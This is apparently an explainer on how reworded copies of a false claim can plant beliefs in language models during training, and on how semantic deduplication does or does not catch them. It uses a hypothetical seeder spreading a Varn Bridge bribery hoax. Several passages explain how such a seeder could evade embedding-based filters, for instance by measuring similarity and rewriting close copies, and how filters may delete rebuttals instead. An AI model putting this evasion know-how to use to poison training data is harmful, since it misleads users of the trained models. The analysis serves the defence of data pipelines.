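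Slocum and colleagues define how deeply a model "believes" a claim by what they can measure. They asked the model direct questions and gave it tasks that involved the claim only indirectly, which for the cake claim included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false, and had another model argue with it. They also checked whether the model's internal activations for the false claim resembled those for true statements.

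Claims that were not absurd mostly passed these tests. The model used them in indirect tasks and usually stuck to them when challenged. Claims that contradict basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text.

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by keeping the total at 40,000 documents and changing the number of different prompts that produced them. At one extreme, all 40,000 were paraphrases of the original description. On direct questions, the paraphrases did about as well as the most varied set. On indirect tasks, more variety gave much better results. So a seeder who only wants a chatbot to answer "bribery" when someone asks about the Varn Bridge could use paraphrases alone. The seeder would do better to write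 different kinds of documents to affect what the chatbot says about the ministry or the safety of other bridges.

Another test comes closer to comparing exact and reworded copies. Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed but used fewer different documents, so each one was repeated more often. For the more plausible claims, they could cut the number of documents substantially without weakening the effect. For one implausible claim, the share of the model's answers that supported it fell from 80% to 50% when they replaced 40,000 documents with 2,000 repeated ones. Variety therefore seems to matter most when a claim contradicts what the model has already learned. A model has probably learned little about a small bridge that would contradict the seeder.

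Slocum and colleagues attributed the claims to famous institutions, to invented ones or to nobody, and the results barely changed. Making the documents more realistic helped much less than making them state the claim clearly and consistently. If the same is true of pretraining, a seeder has little reason to make the Varn sites look respectable.

The effect typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. The 10,000 Varn articles would be enough by that measure, but a seeder would face harder conditions. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on one claim at a time, at the end of its training, with false documents making up half of the added text. In pretraining, the Varn articles would be a tiny part of the mix, and the model would then train on much more text. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which kinds of documents work than about how many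 a seeder would need.

### Why copies of a meaning can push a model the same way

For each batch of text, a training program computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction to change the model's weights so that it predicts that text better. If two documents have gradients that point the same way, training on one also helps the model predict the other. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses this to study when two texts with the same meaning affect training as copies would.

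The researchers used Google's translation service to translate 1,000 English web documents into Chinese, French and German, and made other versions with scrambled characters, missing words or odd capital letters. For a range of models, they then computed the cosine similarity between the gradients of each document and each of its versions. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists of numbers that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. Pairs of unrelated English documents were the baseline.

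In weaker models, the gradient of an English document was often no closer to the gradient of its translation than to that of an unrelated English document. The language of the text mattered more than its content. In more capable models, the translation's gradient was clearly closer. The same change happened during training, and larger models reached it in fewer steps.

Kazdan and colleagues infer that copies that preserve only the meaning of a text affect capable models much as exact copies do. Their measurements support only the weaker conclusion that a translation's gradient is closer to the original's than an unrelated document's is, and it could still be far from identical. They also did not test paraphrases within one language, although translation is arguably the harder case because it shares even fewer tokens with the original.

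This is compatible with the finding that memorization is mostly syntactic, though the two seem to conflict. Kazdan and colleagues use a simple model in their theory that divides a document's gradient into a part common to all documents, a part from its meaning and a part from its wording. If a language model trains on 10,000 identical articles, the meaning and wording parts both add up 10,000 times. With 10,000 rewordings, the meaning parts still add up, but the wording parts point in different directions and mostly cancel out. The language model would then learn much the same content but remember any one text far less well.

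A membership test scores the exact original, so it is sensitive to the wording part. Comparing the gradients of a document and its translation mostly picks up the meaning part. The models also differ. Shilov and colleagues tested none above 2.7 billion parameters, and the gradients of translations align more closely in more capable models. This account fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested it by running both measurements on the same models and texts.

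Neither measurement is evidence of belief in Slocum and colleagues' sense. A gradient describes one small update that would make a text more predictable. A model could get better at predicting articles about bribery at Varn by learning that a certain kind of website makes this accusation, without repeating it to users as fact. Testing whether the model treats the accusation as fact requires asking it questions, as Slocum and colleagues did.

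### How much a crowd of copies counts for

Kazdan and colleagues also derive a formula for how much independent information a set of overlapping documents contains. Suppose a model trains on *n* documents spread evenly over *K* different meanings. Let *a* be the expected cosine similarity between the gradients of two different texts with the same meaning, after subtracting the part common to all documents. Let *σ*² be the average squared length of such a gradient. The derivation has three steps:

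- If all *n* documents were unrelated, the average of their gradients would have a squared length of about *σ*²/*n*, because differences between them partly cancel out.
- Any two documents have a 1/*K* chance of sharing a meaning, and then their gradients reinforce each other by *a*. This raises the squared length to (*σ*²/*n*) × (1 + *a*(*n* − 1)/*K*).
- The effective sample size is the number of unrelated documents that would give the same squared length, or **n_eff = *n* / (1 + *a*(*n* − 1)/*K*)**.

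As *n* grows, the effective sample size approaches a ceiling of *K*/*a*. More capable models have a higher *a* and so a lower ceiling, which makes the same dataset more repetitive for them. If some meanings are more common than others, *K* is the effective number of meanings, which is smaller than the actual number.

If the 10,000 Varn articles share a single meaning, so that *K* is 1, and *a* is 0.1, the effective sample size is 10,000/1,000.9, or about 10. For a developer who wants the model to learn as much as possible from its data, nearly all of these articles are wasted.

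The seeder has more influence than the author of ten articles would. The formula gives a low number because the gradients point the same way, which also means they add up. With these numbers, the combined gradient from the Varn articles is about 32 times as long as the one from 10,000 unrelated documents. This calculation holds the model fixed. In real training, each gradient would shrink as the model learned to predict the story.

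Large datasets also contain more texts with similar meanings than one might expect. Kazdan and colleagues computed embeddings for 192 million documents in a deduplicated educational subset of FineWeb. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers then measured how close each document was to its nearest neighbour in samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents.

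Nearest neighbours get closer as any collection grows. For points scattered evenly in *d* dimensions, the average gap between nearest neighbours (1 minus their cosine similarity) follows a power law, shrinking in proportion to *N*^(−2/*d*), where *N* is the number of documents. If *d* were 20, ten times as many documents would shrink the gap by about a fifth. Real documents followed a power law up to about a million, but beyond 10 million the gap shrank much faster. In a collection of 44 million documents written by a language model, the departure from the power law came at about a tenth of that size.

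This suggests that the web contains many semantic duplicates that deduplication by wording has missed, and that machine-written text contains even more. However, documents that make different claims can also be close together in an embedding, as the engineer's report on rust and the article about bribes would be.

To test whether such repetition harms training, Kazdan and colleagues trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. The smallest models did about as well with a small pool as with a nearly unlimited supply of documents. In larger models, a small pool reduced prediction accuracy, and the reduction grew quickly with model size, so a developer who extrapolated from small test models would underestimate it. The larger models also trained on more text, and therefore on more repeats of each document,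 so size alone may not be the cause.

Kazdan and colleagues used only exact copies in these runs, as a stand-in for semantic duplicates. Models this small would not have recognised semantic duplicates, and the team could not afford to train larger ones. They describe exact copies as a worst case, so the runs give an upper estimate of how much rewordings harm a model's general ability to predict text. The runs can't be used to estimate how many rewordings it takes before a model starts to repeat a particular story.

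## How does deduplication by meaning work?

Methods that compare wording miss the Varn Bridge articles, yet a model can still learn the story from them. The alternative is to compare meaning, which a program does by computing an embedding for each document and treating two documents as copies if their embeddings are close enough. Researchers developed this kind of deduplication to save computing time, and they have mostly judged it by the quality of the models trained on the deduplicated data. There is much less evidence about how many reworded copies it finds.

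### From document to embedding

An encoder is a model that turns a text into an embedding, which is a list of usually several hundred numbers. It first computes a list of numbers for each token, based on that token and the tokens around it. It then produces one list for the whole text, either by averaging the token lists or by using the list for one particular token.

Most sentence encoders learn from pairs of texts that belong together, such as two phrasings of a question, a question and its answer, or a title and its article. Training rewards the encoder for placing each text closer to its partner than to the other texts in the batch. A common loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

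**loss = −log( e^(*s*₊/*τ*) / Σ e^(*s*ⱼ/*τ*) )**

Here *s*₊ is the text's cosine similarity to its partner, the sum runs over every candidate in the batch, including the partner, and *τ* is a small constant. Suppose *τ* is 0.05, the partner has a similarity of 0.6 and the only other candidate has 0.5. The fraction is then 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the partner's similarity increases to 0.7, the fraction rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02.

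Training rewards the encoder for matching a title to its article, just as it does for matching two paraphrases. Texts about the same thing therefore end up close together, even if they make opposite claims.

Some pipelines use an ordinary language model instead. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the best-known method, takes its text embeddings from OPT, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters. Each document's embedding is the list of numbers that the model's last layer produces for the document's last token. OPT was trained only to predict the next token, so its training didn't directly reward giving paraphrases similar embeddings. The embeddings still reflect meaning to some extent, because meaning helps with prediction.

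### SemDeDup step by step

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Compute an embedding for every document.
2. Divide the embeddings into *k* partitions with k-means. This procedure starts with *k* centres, assigns each document to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its documents, and repeats.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of documents within each partition.
4. Treat pairs above a chosen similarity as copies.
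5. Keep one document from each group of copies and drop the rest.

By default, SemDeDup keeps the document in each group that is least similar to the partition's centre. Abbas and colleagues also tried keeping the most similar item or a random one in a dataset of captioned images, and the accuracy of the resulting models differed by only about 0.2 percentage points. The choice could matter much more in the Varn case, where a group might contain nine seeded articles and one rebuttal. The default rule could keep any of the ten, because it doesn't depend on who wrote a text or whether it is true.

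NVIDIA's documentation for NeMo Curator gives essentially the same steps, so any developer with suitable hardware can run them.

### The cost of comparing a billion documents

If k-means divides a billion documents into 100,000 partitions of 10,000 each, every partition has about 50 million pairs of documents, or 5 × 10^12 in total. That is 100,000 times fewer than in the undivided collection. Forming the partitions also takes computation, because each pass of k-means compares every document with every centre.

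The table shows the estimated time for each step on one GPU, the type of chip developers use for training. The estimates are based on embeddings of 768 numbers and an assumed speed of 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, and they exclude the time to move data.

| Step | Comparisons | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of documents | 5 × 10^17 | About 2,100 hours |
| Every document with every centre, one pass | 10^14 | About 26 minutes |
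| Every pair within a partition | 5 × 10^12 | About 77 seconds |

Comparing all pairs, which Abbas and colleagues call intractable, is possible for a billion documents but takes a lot of compute. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents, so ten billion would take over 200,000 hours. Real partitions are uneven, which makes the within-partition step slower than the estimate.

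More partitions do not always save time. For 440 million images, SemDeDup took 163.5 GPU hours with 10,000 partitions, 101.2 with 25,000, and 110.3 with 50,000. The last increase may have occurred because forming the extra partitions took more time than they saved in comparing pairs.

Computing the embeddings can take more compute than comparing them. Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) used 888 GPU hours in *D4* to embed 400 billion tokens with the same small OPT model. At that rate, a billion documents of 700 tokens would take about 1,550 GPU hours.

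### Copies in different partitions

SemDeDup compares documents only within the same partition. If a reworded pair is split between two partitions, both documents stay, however similar they are.

Comparing articles only within partitions loses little when a campaign is large. Suppose the 10,000 Varn articles are spread evenly over 40 partitions, with the travel advice in some and the forum answers in others. The program would compare only about 2.5% of all pairs of Varn articles. But if it recognised every copy within each partition, it would keep one article in each and delete the other 9,960. Partition boundaries therefore protect a story told twice much better than one told thousands of times. The seeder's main protection would be articles within the same partition that differ too much to count as copies.

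Abbas and colleagues split an image dataset into 10,000, 50,000 and 70,000 partitions and found little difference in model accuracy. However, they cut the dataset to the same size each time, so the test can't show how many copies the method missed because they fell in different partitions.

Approximate nearest-neighbour search can recover many of these pairs. It uses an index to find the embeddings closest to a given one without checking them all. With one type of index, the search covers several nearby partitions instead of one. With the partition sizes above, checking ten partitions for each of a billion documents takes about 10^14 comparisons, the same as one pass of k-means. Another type links each embedding to some of its neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the given embedding. Both are approximate because they can miss a true neighbour.

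Kazdan and colleagues made their nearest-neighbour measurements with FAISS, a widely used library for such searches. CuratorKIT, the toolkit by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), uses the same library and saves its index between runs, so it can compare a new text with those it accepted earlier. This would help against a seeder who publishes over several years.

In *Fine-T2I*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a simpler remedy on 44.8 million prompts that a language model had written for image generators. They removed duplicates within each of 128 groups, then across the groups.

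### The threshold

As with MinHash, a lower threshold catches more retellings but also more texts that only resemble one another. Abbas and colleagues set the threshold according to the size they wanted the dataset to have, rather than how similar two copies should be. They tried thresholds on a tenth of the partitions and picked the one that would give that size. This is sensible for saving computation, but it makes the definition of a copy depend on the training budget.

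Other projects use fixed thresholds. Ma and colleagues used a cosine similarity of 0.8, and an example configuration for CuratorKIT uses 0.92. These numbers aren't comparable, because each encoder spreads texts out differently. A fixed threshold also tends to remove a larger share of a larger corpus, because nearest neighbours are closer together there.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *CuraWeb*, which describes an English pretraining corpus of 2 trillion tokens from the Chinese company Meituan. They had GPT-4o label pairs of documents with similarities between 0.90 and 1, and compared four encoders against the labels. One encoder, jina-v3, gave too much weight to how documents began, and over 40% of its high-similarity matches were wrong. The team chose EmbeddingGemma, a Google encoder with 300 million parameters, but it also made many mistakes.

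To reduce these mistakes, Li, Zhou and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a points system. A document gains points for each similar document, and the program generally deletes it only when its score reaches 10.

| Cosine similarity | Points per match | Wrong matches, one match enough | Wrong matches, points system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1 | 8 | 37.5% | 28.03% |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 7 | 34.8% | 21.89% |
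| 0.96 to 0.98 | 6 | 42.2% | 23.13% |
| 0.95 to 0.96 | 5 | 54.5% | 29.70% |
| 0.94 to 0.95 | 4 | 65.8% | 35.49% |
| 0.92 to 0.94 | 3 | 71.6% | 34.45% |
| 0.90 to 0.92 | 2 | 85.0% | 44.37% |

More than a third of single matches were wrong even when the embeddings were nearly identical. At a similarity of 0.90 to 0.92, only about one match in seven was right.

The last column may overstate the improvement, because Li, Zhou and colleagues seem to have calculated its rates by assuming independent errors, although they describe them as empirical results. A document with matches worth 2 points each needs five of them. If each is wrong 85% of the time independently, all five are wrong with probability 0.85^5, or 44.37%. Two matches worth 5 points each are both wrong with probability 0.545^2, or 29.70%. Both results match the table exactly, and the other rows are within two percentage points of what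 the same calculation gives.

Errors in such a corpus are unlikely to be independent. If the encoder mistakes an Ohio salary calculator for a copy of the Texas one, it will probably make the same mistake with the calculators for many other states. The true error rates could therefore be higher.

The points system also happens to help against a seeder, because each article in a large group can collect points from many others. An isolated pair of similar documents will usually survive. Varn articles with similarities of about 0.93 would each need only four such matches to be removed.

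### Long documents

An encoder can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so a pipeline has to shorten long documents or cut them into pieces. If the encoder processes only the beginning of each document, a seeder can disguise a copy by writing a new introduction.

Armingaud and Besançon (2025), in *ManufactuBERT*, split documents into chunks of 512 tokens, embedded each chunk and averaged the embeddings. In a plain average, every chunk counts equally, whatever its length. If a Varn article has 700 tokens, the last 188 influence the average as much as the first 512. If it has 520, the last eight count for half. Two versions of the same story could have quite different embeddings because only one ends with a short line about the author.

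Averaging also loses the order of the chunks, and a single seeded chunk in a long document has little effect on the average.

### Chains of similar documents

As with MinHash, chains of matches can group dissimilar texts. If document A is similar to B, and B is similar to C, a program that keeps only A deletes C even though C may resemble only B, which is also deleted.

Geometry limits how different A and C can be. A cosine similarity of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. Two such steps in the same direction make 52 degrees, a similarity of 0.62, and three make 78 degrees, a similarity of 0.22. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so steps in unrelated directions are more typical. The similarity is then about 0.9^2, or 0.81, after two steps and 0.73 after three. Even so, a long enough chain can connect texts that have little in common.

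In the Varn case, a seeded article might be close to a news report about the allegation, and that report might be close to the ministry's denial. Chaining would then put the allegation and the denial in one cluster and delete one of them. Chaining could also help by connecting a local news version of the narrative to a travel advice version through articles that mix the two.

A program can avoid chains by comparing each document only with those it has already kept. Every deleted document then has at least one similar document left in the corpus, but more of a seeder's looser retellings also remain.

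### D4: removing typical documents as well

Tirumala and colleagues found that some k-means clusters consisted almost entirely of text from one template, such as automatically generated adverts for Nike shoes. These dense clusters used up centres that could have divided the rest of the web text more finely.

The D4 method first uses SemDeDup to reduce the corpus to 75% of its documents. It then runs k-means again on the remaining documents and deletes those closest to the new cluster centres, which are the most typical ones. In the main experiments, the two steps left a quarter of the original documents. Skipping the second k-means run made the models clearly worse.

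D4 could remove Varn articles that SemDeDup had missed, if there were enough of them to form their own cluster. But it would also remove text of any other common kind, whoever wrote it.

### Effects on model quality

To test SemDeDup on text, Abbas and colleagues trained models with 125 million parameters on parts of the web dataset C4. They measured perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. SemDeDup kept 80% of the data and matched the result of Lee and colleagues' near-duplicate method, which kept 96.1%. It also did much better than deleting documents at random. Models trained for more than one pass on the smaller datasets could match a model trained once on all the data, while using 10 to 15% less computation.

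Tirumala and colleagues tested D4 on web text from which they had already removed near-duplicates with MinHash. They trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. With D4, the model needed 20% fewer training steps to reach the same perplexity as one trained on randomly chosen documents, and its average accuracy on 16 language tasks was 2% higher. This saved about 4,300 GPU hours, or 3,412 after subtracting the hours used to compute the embeddings.

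In a smaller test, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained for two passes over 20 billion tokens chosen by D4 had a perplexity of 16.10 on text from sources other than web crawls, compared with 16.27 after one pass over 40 billion randomly chosen tokens. However, training on D4's selection made the model worse at predicting ordinary web pages, because D4 had removed many pages of the most common kinds.

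### Use in large datasets since 2025

CuraWeb is a large pretraining corpus whose developers document this step in detail. MinHash reduced it from 23.29 billion documents to 7.97 billion, and deduplication by meaning then removed a further 19.4%, leaving 6.42 billion. Li, Zhou and colleagues cite the 2025 report on the model dots.llm1 as an example of a stricter approach with a fixed threshold. The pipelines behind FineWeb, Olmo 3 and Beam compare wording instead of meaning.

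Leaving out semantic deduplication lowered the scores of models trained on CuraWeb, but Li, Zhou and colleagues show this only as a curve and don't give a number for the difference. Models trained on the finished corpus averaged 48.07% on ten benchmarks, compared with 46.25% for the best rival corpus. That result also reflects the quality filters and document sampling.

They say that the step finds more duplicates "without sacrificing precision", which is hard to reconcile with their error rates. The share of documents about science, technology, engineering and mathematics also fell from 25.11% to 19.49%. If those shares are accurate, the step deleted about 37% of these documents and only 13% of the others. Some of the deleted technical documents were probably redundant pages, such as tax calculators and colour code charts, but the points system was meant to protect technical writing.

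Researchers have also applied the method to smaller, more specialised datasets. Armingaud and Besançon selected 21 million documents about manufacturing from FineWeb and removed about 80% of them with MinHash and SemDeDup together. Training took a third less time and average scores rose slightly. Armingaud and Besançon do not separate the effects of the two methods, and much of the reduction may come from the same pages appearing in several FineWeb snapshots. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a version of the method for video that removed about 30% of the training data.

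### Rewording meant to escape detection

None of these results measures the method's recall on known paraphrases. Training a model on the remaining text tests whether the deletions did any harm, and labelling the pairs above a threshold measures precision. To measure recall, someone would have to add paraphrases to a large corpus and count how many the method finds. CuraWeb's labelled pairs go no lower than a similarity of 0.90, so they don't include any retellings below that.

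Abbas and colleagues did not design SemDeDup to catch a seeder, and they list "bad or misleading data" among the things it does not address. A seeder can also download EmbeddingGemma, compute the similarities between the Varn articles, and rewrite any that are too similar.

A careless seeder would be easier to catch. Ma and colleagues deliberately varied the subject, style and length of the image prompts, but only 5.56 million of the 44.8 million remained after they applied their threshold of 0.8. This rate can't be applied to web pages, because prompts are much shorter than articles and the threshold was loose. But the result suggests that asking one language model for thousands of variations can produce many texts that an encoder places close together.

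## When do two texts share a claim and not just a topic?

Encoders place texts on the same subject close together, so deduplication by meaning can wrongly flag a rebuttal as a copy of the accusation it rebuts.

### Five texts about a bridge

The third column of the table gives each text's word overlap with the first, which is Jaccard similarity computed on single words.

| Text | Relation to the first | Word overlap | Same claim? |
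|---|---|---|---|
| The Varn Bridge was closed because its inspectors were bribed | – | – | – |
| Nobody can drive across at Varn any more, thanks to the cash that safety examiners pocketed | Paraphrase | 0.08 | Yes |
| It is false that the Varn Bridge was closed because its inspectors were bribed | Debunking | 0.71 | No |
| The Varn Bridge was closed because its bearings were rusted | Different claim, same bridge | 0.67 | No |
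| The Orle Bridge was closed because its inspectors were bribed | Same accusation, different bridge | 0.82 | No |

These texts form ten pairs, and a filter should join only one pair, the accusation and its paraphrase. An investigator might also want to link the Varn and Orle accusations, because a seeder could use one template for many bridges. But a developer who deletes one as a copy of the other loses a separate claim.

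The paraphrase is the least similar to the accusation in wording. Tests suggest that an embedding also often places the other three texts closer to the accusation, even though it reflects meaning and should correct for differences in wording.

### Why an embedding joins the wrong pairs

In one example, *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) uses nine encoders to compare the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase that people had rated as almost equivalent, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Eight encoders placed the negation closer to the original, and the ninth gave a tie. One encoder's cosine similarity to the original was 0.96 for the negation and 0.88 for the paraphrase.

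That example is worse than average. Across pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the encoders put the paraphrase closer to the original than the negation 77% of the time. For pairs rated as roughly equivalent, the negation was closer 52% of the time. Benchmark paraphrases often keep much of the original's wording, so the negation would probably be closer more often when a seeder deliberately rewords a text.

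Part of the reason is how researchers define similarity. The rating scale in the benchmark Cao used runs from different topics to complete equivalence and doesn't mention negation. Encoders also learn what words mean from the words around them, and "real" and "hoax" appear in much the same contexts.

A simplified calculation shows how wording can outweigh a denial. Suppose an embedding has three independent parts that represent subject, polarity (whether the text asserts or denies) and wording, with squared lengths *s*, *p* and *w* that add to 1.

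- A debunking that repeats the accusation's wording reverses only the polarity part. Its cosine similarity to the accusation is *s* − *p* + *w*, or **1 − 2*p***.
- A paraphrase in unrelated words keeps the subject and polarity and loses the wording part. Its similarity is *s* + *p*, or **1 − *w***.

The debunking is therefore closer whenever 2*p* is less than *w*. If *p* is 0.05 and *w* is 0.2, the debunking scores 0.90 and the paraphrase 0.80. Real embeddings don't divide this neatly, but the calculation matches what researchers find when they control for wording.

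Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested whether reversing an instruction or restating it faithfully changes its embedding more, using nine encoder set-ups. In naturally written pairs, reversed instructions had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and faithful restatements about 0.06. The reversal changed the embedding less than the restatement did in all 180 comparisons. Frias then compared reversals and restatements with equal word overlap, and the reversal changed the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. With wording held equal, the two best encoders scored a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time. The embeddings therefore contain information about negation, but differences in wording usually affect them more. The test is small, with ten pairs for each condition and one person's labels.

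*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) provides evidence that the word "not" affects the embeddings produced by encoders that match text to images. Adding the word moved the embeddings of different concepts in similar directions.

Similarity scores are also unreliable when sentences differ in hedging. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) used the encoder MPNet to compare "Global warming is real" with three other sentences. "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, but a sentence saying there is no doubt that it is real scored only 0.78. One saying there is not enough evidence scored 0.72. In Frias's audit, changing "must" to "should" was one of the worst cases. In one of the two test sets, every instruction weakened in this way scored closer to the original than any faithful rewrite did.

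The same problem arises when only a name or a fact changes. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, took 1,000 correct answers and changed only the key fact in each, such as by replacing Paris with Madrid. The average cosine similarity between each original and its altered version was 0.91. An encoder like theirs would probably place the Varn and Orle accusations very close together.

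Word order can also reverse a claim, as in "the minister bribed the inspectors" and "the inspectors bribed the minister". *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduced a dataset of such pairs, including "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Models trained on earlier paraphrase datasets judged fewer than 40% of the pairs correctly. Adding PAWS examples to their training raised this to 85%. The result suggests that these 2019 models had learned from the earlier datasets to treat shared words as a sign of shared meaning.

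### How far better encoders help

Newer encoders do better, but their scores vary. Cao tested encoders on picking the right paraphrase from three sentences that mix negations and opposites. Two older encoders scored 33%, the same as guessing, and eight newer ones averaged 59%. Of three encoders built from large language models, one scored 82% and the other two scored below 60%. Most of the encoders in Cao's and Frias's tests date from 2023 and 2024, so the best current ones may do better.

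Cao also gave more weight to the numbers in an embedding that best separate paraphrases from negations. Learning the weights from 200 examples raised the eight newer encoders' average by about 15 percentage points. This takes little compute because it leaves the encoder unchanged.

Truong and colleagues instead gave MPNet further training on negated and hedged sentences. The similarity between "real" and "hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39. On a search benchmark where an encoder must rank two documents correctly for each of two opposite queries, the score rose from 8% to 41%, where guessing would score 25%. But the encoder's score for clustering documents fell from 43.7 to 36.9, and it got worse at ordinary search. A developer therefore needs one encoder, or at least one set of weights, to find all the texts about Varn and another to separate the accusations from the denials.

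### What it costs to delete a debunking

Frias also tested the redundancy filter in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models. At its default threshold of 0.95, the filter dropped the disagreeing document between 20% and 90% of the time. The rate would probably be lower for web pages, because Frias used short texts and a real rebuttal usually contains a lot of other material.

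Suppose the web contains the 10,000 Varn articles and 50 debunkings. A filter that put them all in one cluster and kept one at random would keep a seeded article 99.5% of the time, leaving the corpus with one copy of the hoax and no rebuttal.

The result is worse if the filter catches debunkings more easily than retellings. This is likely, because a debunking tends to quote the accusation, while a seeder's retelling avoids its wording. If the filter deleted 90% of the debunkings and 20% of the seeded articles, 5 debunkings and 8,000 seeded articles would remain. The ratio of seeded articles to debunkings would then be 1,600 to 1, eight times higher than before filtering.

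A filter should require much stronger evidence before it merges texts that may disagree, because a debunking merged by mistake may be one of the few documents that correct the story. Missing a retelling only leaves one more copy among thousands.

### Clustering claims instead of documents

A more careful method compares individual claims. Researchers developed most of its steps for fact-checking and for detecting invented answers from chatbots. For web text, the procedure would be:

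1. A language model splits each document into short claims that make sense on their own.
2. An encoder computes an embedding for each claim.
3. A nearest-neighbour search finds the most similar claims, which become candidates for a match.
4. A model checks whether each claim in a pair implies the other.
5. A model labels the document's stance, meaning whether it asserts the claim, denies it or only reports it.
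6. The program groups equivalent claims and separates the documents in each group by stance.

Here the embedding only has to find candidates, so a debunking among them does no harm. But the paraphrase has to be among them too. If the search returns 20 candidates and all of them are debunkings, reports of rust or accusations about other bridges, step 4 will never test the paraphrase. Fact-checkers face a similar search problem when they look for an earlier check of a claim.

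Some projects stop at the third step. Roy Dipta and colleagues, for example, removed any claim with a cosine similarity of 0.70 or more to one they had already kept. With MPNet, that threshold would merge "real" with "hoax", but they used a different encoder, so their error rate could be lower.

### Splitting documents into claims

A Varn article might contain the sentence "Two of them have since admitted taking the money." To compare it with other claims, a program needs a version that names the inspectors, the bridge and the bribe. Researchers call this rewriting decontextualization. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes it, along with a check for whether anyone could verify the claim. The check excludes examples and hypotheticals.

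Language models are fairly good at splitting text into claims and adding the context each claim needs. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) had a model split biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, and they agreed with the split every time. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) reports that reviewers accepted 76 of 80 sentences to which a model had added context. In three of the four failures, the model had added outside information, such as a remark that fossil fuel vehicles have internal combustion engines. A model that fills gaps from its own knowledge could name the wrong bridge when the subject is as obscure as Varn.

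These tests used fairly plain text. A more serious error is to drop a hedge or the name of the person making the claim. Farquhar and colleagues asked their model for the factual propositions in a text, but not for who asserts them or how firmly. From "Officials deny that the inspectors took bribes", a model could wrongly extract "The inspectors took bribes", and the denial would then count as another copy of the accusation.

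Truong and colleagues found a similar error when they had GPT-3.5 write negated sentences. The original sentence reported a Red Cross figure of 400 dead, which Mexican officials disputed. GPT-3.5 wrote "400 were not dead", leaving out both the Red Cross and the officials' dispute. The task was different from extraction, and GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the example shows that a model can lose such details when it shortens a sentence. A program could guard against this by storing the speaker and the degree of certainty with each claim.

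### The two-way entailment rule

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Models for natural language inference (NLI) take two texts and label the relation as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Farquhar and colleagues use these labels to group answers from a chatbot:

**Two texts mean the same thing if the first entails the second and the second entails the first.**

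"The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" pass because each entails the other. Context can also matter: the single word "Paris" entails the full sentence only when it answers a question about France's capital. When applied correctly to the five bridge texts, the rule separates the debunking, the rust claim and the Orle claim from the accusation.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which introduced this way of grouping answers, reports that the method agreed with human labels for 92.7% of answers from one question set and 95.5% from another. But many matches could still be wrong when true copies are rare. Suppose a claim has 100 candidates, 10 of them true copies, and the model wrongly rejects 5% of true copies and wrongly accepts 5% of the other texts. On average, it would accept 9.5 true copies and 4.5 other texts, so about a third of its matches would be wrong. If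 90 of the 100 were true copies, it would accept 85.5 of them and only 0.5 other texts. The method should therefore work best on large campaigns.

NLI models may also be less accurate on texts that differ more. Hoche and colleagues tested them on pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence about the capital of France. The average score was only 0.29, where 1 means full agreement. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) also warns that small changes in wording can cause equivalent answers to be separated. In Frias's audit, an NLI model distinguished faithful rewrites from altered ones fairly well on one set of texts, scoring 0.83, but did little better than chance, at 0.53, on a separately written set of only 40 pairs.

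Added detail is an even bigger problem for a seeder's articles. Farquhar and colleagues describe how the two-way rule once separated answers that gave a full date from answers that gave only the year. Similarly, "The inspectors took €5,000 each to close the Varn Bridge" entails that they took bribes, but the general accusation doesn't entail the amount. If every Varn article includes a different invented sum, date or name, the rule could split the campaign into thousands of clusters.

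A looser rule fixes this. In their test on biographies, Farquhar and colleagues accepted a match if at least one text entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) argues that entailment in one direction can be enough, and uses the stronger of the two directions. But under this rule, the general accusation matches both an article about €5,000 bribes and one about €50,000 bribes, although those two articles contradict each other.

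Hoche and colleagues replace entailment with an encoder trained to place two correct answers to the same question close together and a wrong answer further away. In their tests, the encoder raised the average score for flagging a chatbot's wrong answers from 0.68 to 0.76. Web pages do not come with questions, so a language model would have to write one for each claim, such as "Why did the Varn Bridge close?" Farquhar and colleagues had a model do this for their biographies and found that this step caused most of the errors in their procedure.

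### From pairs to clusters

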